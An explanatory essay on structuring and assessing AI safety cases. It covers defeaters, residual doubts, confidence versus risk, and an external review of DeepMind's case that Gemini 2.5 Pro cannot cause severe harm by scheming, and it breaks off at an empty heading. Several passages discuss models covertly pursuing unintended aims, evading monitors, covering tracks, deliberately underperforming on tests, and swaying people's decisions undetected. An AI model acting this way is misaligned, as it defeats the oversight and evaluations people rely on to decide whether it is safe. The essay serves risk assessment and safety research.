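# Accepting the Risk from Unresolved Doubts in AI Safety Cases

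## Safety cases and the doubts they leave open

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and the car industry, health care and high-rise building have since adopted it. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, took it up recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic in 2024.

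Safety cases are attractive partly because they put the burden of proof on the developer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A list of completed tests is not enough, because someone still has to explain why passing them makes serious harm sufficiently unlikely. The developer may use whatever methods suit the system, which helps in a field without settled standards. A reviewer then looks for faults in the argument, and a board or regulator uses the result to decide whether to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

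In any case, testing alone could not establish that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of a system on board a commercial aircraft. To show by testing alone that it fails critically no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 115,000 years. Instead, they reason from the design, their checks on it and a feasible amount of testing. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that others can challenge it.

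### A small example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted an argument that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. Cut down to its upper levels, and with invented results, it looks like this:

- Top claim: deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- First supporting claim: the model would not raise the skill of attackers who use known kinds of attack. The evidence is a set of tests in which the model scored below the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
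- Second supporting claim: the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence is the developer's monitoring for such attacks, together with a successful rehearsal of its procedure for taking the model offline.
- Side condition: known and new kinds of attack are, between them, all the attacks there are.

The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can score them because the model either finds the string or doesn't. They only indirectly measure what matters, which is whether a novice with the model's help could find and exploit weaknesses in, say, a power grid.

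The side condition is easy to overlook, but it is a premise of the argument. Without it, both supporting claims could be true and the top claim false, because there might be a third kind of attack that neither covers. A side condition is often the claim that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues leave this one as an assumption, since an attack either resembles known attacks or does not.

An argument from inability suits a weak model. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue that safeguards would hold or that the model would not misuse its abilities, but this argument has the same kinds of parts.

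### Defeaters and what becomes of them

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters by the part they cast doubt on.

Some doubts contradict a claim outright. If a security firm reported that a novice had used the model to break into a power company, that report would count directly against the first supporting claim.

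Other doubts concern the evidence. The evaluators may have failed to draw out everything the model can do. A determined attacker might give it better tools or train it further on a private collection of software flaws. Commercial pressure may also have led the evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly.

A defeater can also be a doubt about the inference connecting the claims and test results, rather than about the claims or results themselves. In the template, raising an attacker's skill means moving a person to a higher tier of ability. Suppose a model leaves its users' skill unchanged but lets them attack ten times as often. Both supporting claims can remain true while cyber risk rises. The side condition is true by definition, but it does not rule out this case because it lists kinds of attack and does not address their number. Goemans and colleagues identify larger and more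 frequent attacks as a topic for further work.

Feakins and colleagues object to a different weakness in the branch on new kinds of attack, where the template puts evidence directly under a very broad claim with no argument to connect the two. Barrett and colleagues supply an argument, using hypothetical details. In their version, the developer can detect a new kind of attack and withdraw the model within seven days, and no such attack in the past has done more than a billion dollars of damage in the seven days after its detection. Breaking the claim into these steps makes specific doubts easier to state. There may be delays between detecting an attack, reviewing the case and shutting the model down. Staff under pressure may not follow a procedure that they carried out well in rehearsal. The damage limit also leaves out harms that aren't financial.

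Three things can then happen to a defeater. First, the developer may refute it by showing that it is false. For example, an independent team could retrain the model on worked solutions, give it good tools and run the tests again. If the scores stay well below the threshold, that refutes the worry about hidden ability, at least for attackers with similar resources. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the refuted defeater in the file, because the next reviewer will probably raise the same doubt.

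The investigation may instead show that the defeater is true, or "sustained". The developer then has to change the system or the argument. To deal with the doubt about the number of attacks, it could limit how fast any one account can use the model, or add a third supporting claim about volume with its own evidence. Narrowing the top claim would also remove the defeater, but it would leave the decision-maker with a claim that covers less of the risk.

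A defeater can also stay open, neither refuted nor removed by a change. Goemans and colleagues give an example that is hard to resolve: a new kind of attack might do its harm before anyone monitoring for it can notice and respond. Nobody can test for this directly, since nobody knows what the attack would look like. Faster monitoring helps but doesn't remove the doubt, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the files that anyone needs to run it, no procedure can take every copy offline. While such a defeater is open, the top claim lacks support unless the developer knowingly accepts the defeater as a residual doubt.

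Records matter most where someone has dismissed a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes an entry for each defeater that gives the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the damage the defeater could do to the argument. If an assumption later fails, reviewers know which judgements to reopen.

### Risk, confidence and the cost of being wrong

"There is a small risk that the case is wrong" can mean several things, and it helps to pull them apart.

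The top claim, that cyber risk is not unacceptable, already allows for some risk, and a developer can put a number on it. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, unacceptable risk begins at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Such a figure describes how often harm would happen in the world if the claim were true.

Confidence is the probability an assessor assigns to a claim being true. Barrett and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny all day. If past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. Confidence in a claim is separate from what the claim says, even when the claim is itself a probability. For example, a developer may claim that a certain harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and be 95% confident in that claim.

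A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 90% confident that a system reaches the third of four standard levels of safety integrity. With some further modelling, they might be 99% confident that it is better than the second level.

Neither number measures the harm that would follow if the doubt proved correct. Suppose two people hear the same 95% forecast of sun, and one plans a picnic while the other takes the roof off a house. They are equally confident, but rain would do the second far more harm. For the developer, the equivalent of the rain damage is the harm that would follow if, say, the shutdown procedure failed under pressure, and both its likelihood and its severity matter. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how likely it is that the assessors were wrong to set aside each doubt left in a case, and what the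 worst consequence would be.

Suppose a developer claims that its model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a billion-dollar cyber incident, and is 95% confident of this. Suppose also that if the claim is false, the chance is really 1 in 50. Taking the claim at its limit, the overall chance is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195,

or nearly double the figure in the claim, and slightly more than half of it comes from the 5% doubt. Make the chance under a false claim 1 in 5, and the total rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed figure, with no change at all in the claim or the confidence. Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of two quantities, the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument, and they leave the function unspecified. As the arithmetic shows, those two cannot fix the answer without a third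 number, for how bad things are when the claim is false.

### Indefeasible belief

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method for building and judging safety cases, including how thoroughly developers should deal with doubts before relying on a case. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of reasoning to be deductive, meaning that the supporting claims and the side condition together guarantee the parent claim. If a step only makes the parent claim likely, it leaves a gap where a doubt can go unnoticed. They want evidence that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, so a low test score is weak evidence if a dangerous model would have got the same score. They also want developers to search for defeaters as deliberately as safety engineers search for hazards, partly because people building a case for a system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour.

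The aim is belief that is "indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge. It means the assessors have looked for doubts and dealt with them thoroughly and well enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

This falls short of certainty. Rushby (2020) points out in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that knowing a system to be safe would take omniscience, so people have to settle for well-justified belief. The argument has the form of a proof, but its premises come from tests and expert judgement, so both the premises and the conclusion are only plausible. Doubts may also remain, provided that the assessors have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a system that can withstand the failure of one sensor. Past records suggest that this is enough, though two sensors could fail together.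 Engineers who have considered that possibility and judged its risk negligible may still hold an indefeasible belief, but engineers who never thought of it cannot, even if they built an identical system.

Nobody can prove that a search for doubts was complete, so confidence that none remain is itself a judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that AI safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and that current methods struggle to find AI hazards comprehensively, so relying on a case may create a false sense of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence needs near-complete understanding of how a system works, and in their 2024 account they mainly have in mind conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear plant. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Their method still seems worth using on one, if only because it forces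 known doubts into the open, but the result probably shows only that none of the doubts people found would change the decision.

### What a deployment decision needs

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it by the standards they thought right for a deployment decision. They praised its clarity but had trouble establishing what it covered. It was unclear whether the case had informed any decision or was a research exercise, whether "AI model" meant the bare model or the model with tools and memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also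 did not specify what behaviour would invalidate the case, although it was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.

DeepMind's argument depended on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, but it did not define "severe harm". The reviewers cited two incidents against the claim. A faulty CrowdStrike software update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, and an erroneous software release in 2012 lost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. Without a threshold for severity, nobody can say whether either incident counts against the claim. The reviewers therefore had to supply their own, and its financial part was a loss of more than a billion dollars. By that measure, only the CrowdStrike incident counts.

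DeepMind had also listed defeaters to its own argument, which few developers do. But it neither estimated the risk they posed nor explained why that risk was acceptable. A decision-maker could learn from the list what might be wrong with the case, but not how much it mattered.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that under time pressure, and with AI now drafting some of the paperwork, a complete and coherent safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. They propose that the decision-maker write a short case for their own understanding, including what they do not understand and whether it matters. They have devised tests of that understanding but have not yet tried them.

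Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that AI safety cases start too late. In aerospace, engineers develop the safety argument alongside the design, so they can remove a hazard while the design is still easy to change. If a developer writes the case only after the model exists, removing a defeater may mean retraining the model, while accepting it requires no immediate work.

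## When an unresolved doubt makes a safety case incomplete

Accepting a defeater may spare a developer from retraining its model, but under Assurance 2.0 the developer must still justify accepting it. A draft case may contain gaps and uninvestigated doubts. When the case goes to its assessors, every branch must end in evidence, a justified assumption or, occasionally, a calculation, and no defeater may remain open unless the developer has accepted it as a residual doubt. A case that doesn't meet these requirements is incomplete, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, would draw no conclusion from it.

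### True, false and unsupported

To work out how much of a case an open defeater affects, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give each claim one of three values. Besides true and false, a claim can be "unsupported", which means that the argument has not established it. The values pass upwards from the evidence to the top claim by a few rules:

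- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless the developer has marked it as an assumption and justified it, in which case it counts as true.
- A claim that rests on other claims is true if all of them are true and the side condition is too. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A defeater that proves false has no effect. If it is true, or if nobody has settled the matter, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported, however much evidence there is for that claim.

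Their example is a newly installed electric light. The top claim, that the light works, rests on three claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each in order. The side condition is that nothing else matters. Someone then objects that all three might work today and fail next week. This leaves the side condition unsupported, and therefore the top claim too, although nobody has found fault with the bulb, the switch or the wiring. The electrician can answer part of the objection by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. But nobody has looked into how soon the switch or the wiring might fail, so the defeater stays open. Bloomfield and colleagues would then rewrite the case to cover the light's future as well as its present state.

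In a larger argument, an unresolved doubt about one claim can also affect other claims that depend on it. In the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues support the seven-day limit for withdrawing the model partly by claiming that monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within a day. Suppose someone doubts that monitoring is that fast, and nobody can settle the question.

| Claim | Before the doubt | While the doubt is open |
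|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects a new kind of attack within one day | True | Unsupported |
| The developer can detect such an attack and withdraw the model within seven days | True | Unsupported |
| The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack | True | Unsupported |
| The model would not raise the skill of attackers using known kinds of attack | True | True |
| Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk | True | Unsupported |

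One doubt about the speed of monitoring leaves four claims unsupported, including the top one. The branch on known kinds of attack is unaffected, so the developer can see which part of the case needs work.

Slow monitoring weakens the argument for safety, but it does not make the top claim false, because it does not show that anyone will use the model for a new kind of attack. If all the supporting claims are true, their parent claim is true, but the parent can still be true if one of them fails. A claim becomes false only when something directly contradicts it, for instance when a model passes tests that it should have failed.

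The difference between a false top claim and an unsupported one may not matter much to a decision-maker. With the burden of proof on the developer, an unsupported top claim is enough to stop deployment.

Under the rule, a trivial doubt has the same effect as a grave one, and strong evidence elsewhere cannot make up for either. Some other methods are more flexible. Carneades, a computer system for evaluating arguments, lets users weight the reasons for and against a claim, and under one of its standards the claim stands if a reason for it outweighs every reason against it. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, leaves the effect of a challenge to expert judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people often have to reason from conflicting information, as a doctor does in an emergency room, but they think people should resolve such conflicts before a safety case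 is finished.

The one exception to the way doubt spreads is a step in which any one of several supporting claims would be enough. The parent claim then stays true as long as one of them is true. Bloomfield and colleagues see little use for such steps in arguments that a system is safe, but Google DeepMind's scheming case has one.

### How a defeater can stay in the case

Bloomfield and Rushby let a defeater stay unresolved if the developer assesses its risk, judges that risk insignificant and records the judgement in the case. The defeater is then a residual doubt, and it counts as false under the rules for passing values upwards, just as if someone had refuted it. In the cyber example, all four claims would become true again, though the monitoring would be no faster.

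Even when a defeater is sustained, meaning the developer knows for certain that the flaw exists, the developer may still accept the risk, provided it can justify calling the flaw insignificant.

A developer who accepts the risk from a doubt instead of resolving it must therefore show that the risk is insignificant. Bloomfield and Rushby leave these residual doubts out both when they check whether an argument is sound, meaning that its evidence is good enough and its reasoning holds, and when they calculate confidence in the top claim. They acknowledge that it is odd to gain confidence that a system has no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal some. They defend this on the grounds that the risk from those doubts is insignificant, which assessors must confirm before they call the argument sound. If the assessors are wrong, nothing else in the check will reveal the mistake. A developer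 who leaves out a doubt when nobody has assessed its risk has removed an objection without answering it.

Bloomfield and Rushby require proof only that the risk from a doubt is well below an acceptable limit. For now, they would leave both the risk and the limit to the documented judgement of experts. The developer has to eliminate or reduce any doubt whose risk is above the limit. They also grade doubts by severity, which matters once a case contains many of them. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method requires a risk assessment but does not provide a way to carry one out.

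A developer could instead turn the doubt into an assumption. If engineers have designed a system to withstand two faults, they can assume that no more than two will occur, and the assumption then counts as true. The assumption needs its own justification, so in principle the developer saves no work. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to leave the defeater visible and accept it, because this admits more explicitly that a third fault might happen. A reader can easily mistake an assumption for a harmless statement of scope.

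### Kinds of residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by asking how a claim could be false when the case for it looked complete. One possibility is that a step was not deductive, so its supporting claims could all be true and the parent still false. Another is that the parts of the argument do not fit together, but software can check for that. Otherwise, the fault must lie in the content. Either the evidence does not show what the developer took it to show, or a step of reasoning does not hold for this system. The chance that at least one of these things has gone wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so

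P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts),

where each term on the right is the chance that doubts of that kind are correct. The inequality holds only if the assessors have identified all the doubts. It also limits the chance of the claim being false, which is not the same as the harm that would follow.

A deductiveness doubt is a suspicion that a step in the argument is missing something. For example, a system that can withstand two faults might encounter three. In the cyber case, the worry that attackers might strike ten times as often is also a deductiveness doubt.

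Evidential doubts concern the link between evidence and claim. Assessors should already have weighed each piece of evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby reserve this category mainly for small doubts that affect many pieces at once. Their example is software that looks for errors in code without running it. It raises many false alarms, and reviewers may occasionally dismiss a real error. Each mistake may matter little, but a developer who considered every result separately could overlook their combined effect. The suspicion that a model deliberately does badly on tests would also affect many pieces of evidence in an AI safety case, though few people would call that doubt small.

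An interior doubt concerns a step of reasoning that is deductive in form but may not apply to the system in question. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if the problem is an unconvincing written justification, the developer should write a better one, though in some circumstances it may accept the doubt. They don't allow the developer to leave the doubt in the case if the step itself might be wrong. The consequences could be serious, so someone must investigate and eliminate it.

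Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a fourth kind, contextual doubt, for uncertainties about the outside world that the developer does not control. They have in mind something like the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car, the conditions in which it is designed to drive safely. An AI developer might doubt, for example, whether its assumptions about the attackers it faces will still hold in a year.

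Contextual doubt does not seem to be a separate kind in the same sense as the others. Bloomfield and Rushby's system that meets a third fault also faces an uncertain environment, and they classify that doubt by the gap it leaves in the argument. A contextual doubt will normally enter a case through a missing premise, weak evidence or a step that no longer applies, so adding a fourth term to the inequality would risk counting it twice. The label is still useful for choosing a remedy, because more testing before release will not settle how the world will change, but monitoring after release may show when an assumption has stopped being true.

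### Which defeater to tackle first

A developer with many open defeaters and a release date has to decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues suggest taking four things into account:

- how much the defeater could reduce the probability assigned to the top claim;
- how much damage it could do to the logic of the argument;
- how likely it is that investigation will sustain it;
- how much effort it would take to resolve.

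The order in which a developer addresses defeaters affects which ones are left when time runs out, but not which ones need an answer, since a single one can leave the top claim unsupported. If the order depends heavily on effort, the hardest doubts come last, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to accept them. There is a good argument for starting with any step of reasoning that might be wrong, whatever the effort, because the developer cannot accept that kind of doubt later, and correcting the step may make the evidence gathered to support it irrelevant.

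Developers are also badly placed to find the defeaters in their own cases. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest argument for one side. They want the developers' colleagues who did not build the case to attack it, followed by outsiders. They cite an external review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe.

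### The external review of DeepMind's case

The most thorough published example of such an attack on an AI safety case is probably *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026. The evaluation group METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Six people each spent about a day a week on the DeepMind review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before, but the team also included Bloomfield. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, so their findings are closer to one side's argument than to a balanced assessment.

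DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The first ability is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is at least basic situational awareness, which involves knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for these abilities with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It bases the need for stealth on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

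The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They could already see that the case was incomplete. They then drew up their own model of a deployed system, with eleven components including memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve its work. By their account, DeepMind's tests examined only one of the eleven, the language model itself. The reviewers also identified ways the system could cause severe harm. Two members each checked half of the argument's elements, then criticised each other's work. Finally, the team developed three counter-arguments, against DeepMind's reliance on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model but not the organisation running it.

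Some of the routes to harm needed neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent control over systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing the danger. The new settings then cause a failure under normal load, and it spreads across Google Cloud. Although DeepMind could fairly reply that this is an accident and that its paper is about scheming, the paper's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. That claim did not mention scheming, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose.

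The reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether those results would be more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the tested behaviour, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, were very informative about stealth. In DeepMind's results, models also swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, which hardly supports relying on human oversight. The reviewers gave these judgements in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found this weighing exercise instructive but made little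 direct use of its results.

Their list of defeaters has 20 entries, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Five of those ten challenge the first half of the argument. For example, a model may act faster than the people overseeing it, or commercial pressure may lead the company to oversee the model less closely than it oversees its staff. Any one of the five, if unresolved, leaves the top claim unsupported.

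The other five challenge the tests. DeepMind needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so under the exception for alternative claims, a flaw in the stealth tests alone would not weaken the case if the situational awareness tests were sound. But DeepMind acknowledged that both sets of tests might be too hard or too specific, and that the model might have performed below its ability on both. The same doubts therefore undermine both alternatives.

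DeepMind called its defeaters important but said its case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind considered the remaining risk acceptable. But DeepMind had neither estimated that risk nor justified accepting it, so under the completeness rule its ten defeaters were still open and none counted as a residual doubt. The reviewers did not assess confidence in the top claim because they saw little value in doing so for an incomplete case.

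### Whether the remaining risks can be accepted

The reviewers also wrote that residual risks "cannot be accepted" if a case has unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this would stop developers from accepting the risk from unresolved doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow. A developer would have to remove or reduce every defeater before accepting any residual risk, and some doubts, such as those about attacks nobody has imagined, would block deployment forever. The literal reading also conflicts with the reviewers' advice in the same passage that any defeaters left in a case should be residual doubts whose risk someone has assessed, communicated and accepted.

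In their recommendations to developers, they say more carefully that a case is incomplete, and cannot support a deployment decision, if it has unmitigated defeaters and no argument for accepting the risk. This reading is consistent with Assurance 2.0. The obstacle to acceptance is the missing argument, and DeepMind could in principle supply one for some of its defeaters without refuting them.

It probably could not do so for all of the defeaters. The reviewers did not sort them by kind, but several of DeepMind's own defeaters are about the comparison between models and employees. If a model can do harm through speed or superhuman coding skill, oversight that works on people may not work on the model, even if it is poor at stealth. One could call this a missing premise, which DeepMind might add and defend. But if one instead considers the inference from people to models wrong, Bloomfield and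 Rushby would not accept leaving the doubt unresolved, however low its estimated risk.

The completeness rule can put candid developers at a disadvantage. The software for Assurance 2.0 treats each step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it, so a developer that lists no defeaters can produce a case that looks complete, while one that lists ten has an incomplete case. DeepMind's candor made its own case easier to fault, and the reviewers worried that criticism like theirs might discourage developers from publishing. The rule works fairly only if people outside the company also search for defeaters, as the reviewers did when they added ten of their own.

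DeepMind might reply that the case was a research exercise and never the basis for a deployment, but the evidence on this is mixed. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's public summary of the model, cites the case and reports that an experimental version had not reached the level of ability that would trigger an alert. The Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's policy on severe risks, allows external deployment only after an acceptable assessment against such levels. But the version the reviewers read came out after the case and the model card, and it describes DeepMind's approach to misalignment as exploratory and its misalignment thresholds as illustrative.

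If the paper was research, the reply defends it well. Assurance 2.0 allows open defeaters in a draft, and researchers ought to list the weaknesses of their own argument. The reviewers also attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. The reply is a much weaker defence of the deployment. DeepMind deployed the model, so it either relied on some other assessment of the risk from scheming or accepted that risk without a complete argument. The reviewers acknowledge that DeepMind may have unpublished supporting documents, but outsiders cannot rely on a risk acceptance they cannot examine.

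For deployment, the reviewers want developers to quantify the risk from each remaining defeater. This is stricter than Bloomfield and Rushby, who would accept expert judgement that the risk is well below the limit. The August 2026 paper on decision-makers' understanding, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, has a table of defeaters that rates the open items in words instead of numbers. These ratings give a decision-maker some way to tell the doubts apart, which DeepMind's list did not, and they avoid precision that nobody can justify. To support acceptance, though, the people using them would have to agree how much risk each word allows, since two readers can easily attach very different figures to the same word.

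## Estimating the risk from one unresolved doubt

Numbers avoid the ambiguity of words, but someone has to be able to justify them. To estimate the risk from a single doubt, a developer needs three numbers: the probability that the doubt is true, the probability that it leads to harm in a given year if it is true, and the severity of that harm.

Take an invented example. Evaluators have found that a model cannot guide a novice through a certain kind of attack, but a reviewer suspects that they failed to draw out everything it can do. The developer looks into this and arrives at three estimates:

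- There is a 5% chance that the model can in fact guide a novice through the attack.
- If it can, there is a 1% chance per year that someone uses it to cause an incident.
- An incident would kill 100 people.

The yearly chance of an incident because of this doubt is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. Multiplying by 100 deaths gives an average of 0.05 deaths a year, although nearly every year would have no deaths and a rare year would have 100.

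| Change to the estimates | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| The doubt is ten times as likely to be true (50%) | 5 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| An incident is ten times as likely if the doubt is true (10%) | 5 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| An incident kills ten times as many people (1,000) | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| All three | 5 in 100 | 50 |

Making any one input ten times smaller likewise divides the expected deaths by ten. But expected deaths alone don't show which input changed. An increase in severity doesn't change the chance of an incident, so a decision-maker who worries especially about very large disasters needs to see chance and severity separately. Errors also multiply, so if all three estimates are ten times too low, the true figure is a thousand times higher.

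The first estimate only makes sense if the doubt is worded precisely. "The evaluation understated the model's capability" is almost certainly true, since more effort nearly always gets a little more out of a model. The 5% is the probability of a narrower statement, that the error was large enough to matter to a novice attacker. The developer's threshold for "large enough" also affects the second estimate, so the same people should probably make both estimates.

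The example also assumes no risk if the doubt is false. If the chance of an incident would have been 0.1% a year anyway, the doubt adds only 0.05 × (0.01 − 0.001), or 4.5 in 10,000 a year.

When harms are rare, experience corrects a bad estimate very slowly. The model either has the ability or lacks it, so the true yearly chance of harm is either 1% or zero, and a year without an incident is almost equally likely in both cases. By Bayes' rule, one such year lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 5% to 4.95%, and ten lower it to about 4.5%.

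The multiplication is useless when severity is extreme. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The product would then be infinite too, however small the other numbers were, so nobody could use it to compare doubts.

### Tests without a failure

The arithmetic is easy, and the difficulty lies in finding the inputs. Testing looks like the most objective source. Suppose a filter is meant to block requests for help with an attack, and it blocks all of the *n* requests in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

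(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 tests with no failures, the bound is about 1%. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests with no failures.

This result alone does not establish a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on which rates the assessor considered plausible before the test. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability is about 95%. It should be lower if the assessor already had good reason to distrust the filter.

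The bound also covers only one request, and attackers can try again. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose the filter passes 3,000 tests, which gives a bound of 0.1%. In use, however, 1% of the requests it receives are in a coded form that the testers never tried, and it misses half of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound. More tests of the original kind would lower the bound without changing the real rate. Repetition can also make the bound too low. If the 3,000 requests are 30 requests, each reworded a hundred times, the developer may learn little more from them than from 30 independent tests, for which the bound is about 10%.

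*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a developer has to establish before it can apply test results to real use. It describes an imaginary AI assistant whose developer pays a "red team" to get past its safeguards. The developer has to argue that the test requests represent what attackers would ask for, that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use, that the red team is more skilled than the attackers and at least as well equipped, and that the model behaves in the test as it will after release. The only evidence for the first claim is expert assessment, so a figure that seems to come from testing depends partly on judgement.

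The bound doesn't help with the invented doubt about capability, because it applies only under the conditions the evaluators tested. A model that fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row probably succeeds less than 1% of the time under those conditions. The reviewer is worried that attackers will use better tools and more patience than the evaluators did, and more tests under the evaluators' conditions can't resolve that.

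### The worst case when the doubt is true

Sometimes a developer can say how likely a doubt is but not what would happen if it were true. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues, who study the reliability of safety-critical software, worked out how much risk such a doubt could add at most. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − *x* that a system's probability of failure is at most *y*. In the worst case that fits this belief, the probability is exactly *y* if the assessor is right, and the system is certain to fail if the assessor is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

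(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*,

and it cannot be higher than that.

With 95% confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, *x* is 0.05 and *y* is 0.001. The bound is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. If engineers made the system ten times more reliable but the assessor were no more confident, the bound would fall only to about 0.0501. Halving the doubt instead would lower it to about 0.026. To get a bound of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need something like 99.95% confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 2,000.

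The earlier example of a billion-dollar cyber incident used the same two figures, but its total was about 2 in 1,000 because it used 1 in 50 as the chance of an incident if the claim is false. If the developer cannot defend 1 in 50, or any other figure below certainty, the total becomes 51 in 1,000. Likewise, without its 1% estimate, the doubt about capability would carry a yearly risk of 5 in 100 instead of 5 in 10,000.

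The bound is usually far too pessimistic as an estimate, because a system that is worse than its assessors believed is rarely certain to fail. A modest amount of successful use is enough to rule out certain failure. Suppose the system in the example handles 100 independent and realistic demands without failing. The worst case is now a system with a failure probability of about 1% per demand, which is high enough to matter but low enough to give the system a fair chance of surviving 100 demands. Applying Bayes' rule to that case lowers the bound from 0.051 to about 0.0012.

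That relief is hard to get for the harms that worry AI developers most. A realistic "demand" would be a serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack, and nobody can stage a hundred of those. If the unit is a year of deployment, the developer would have to wait a century. The developer may do better to look for an argument that limits the harm even if the doubt is true. For example, if separate safeguards would keep the yearly chance of an incident at or below 1% whatever the model can do, a 5% doubt about its abilities adds at most 5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk.

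### Asking experts

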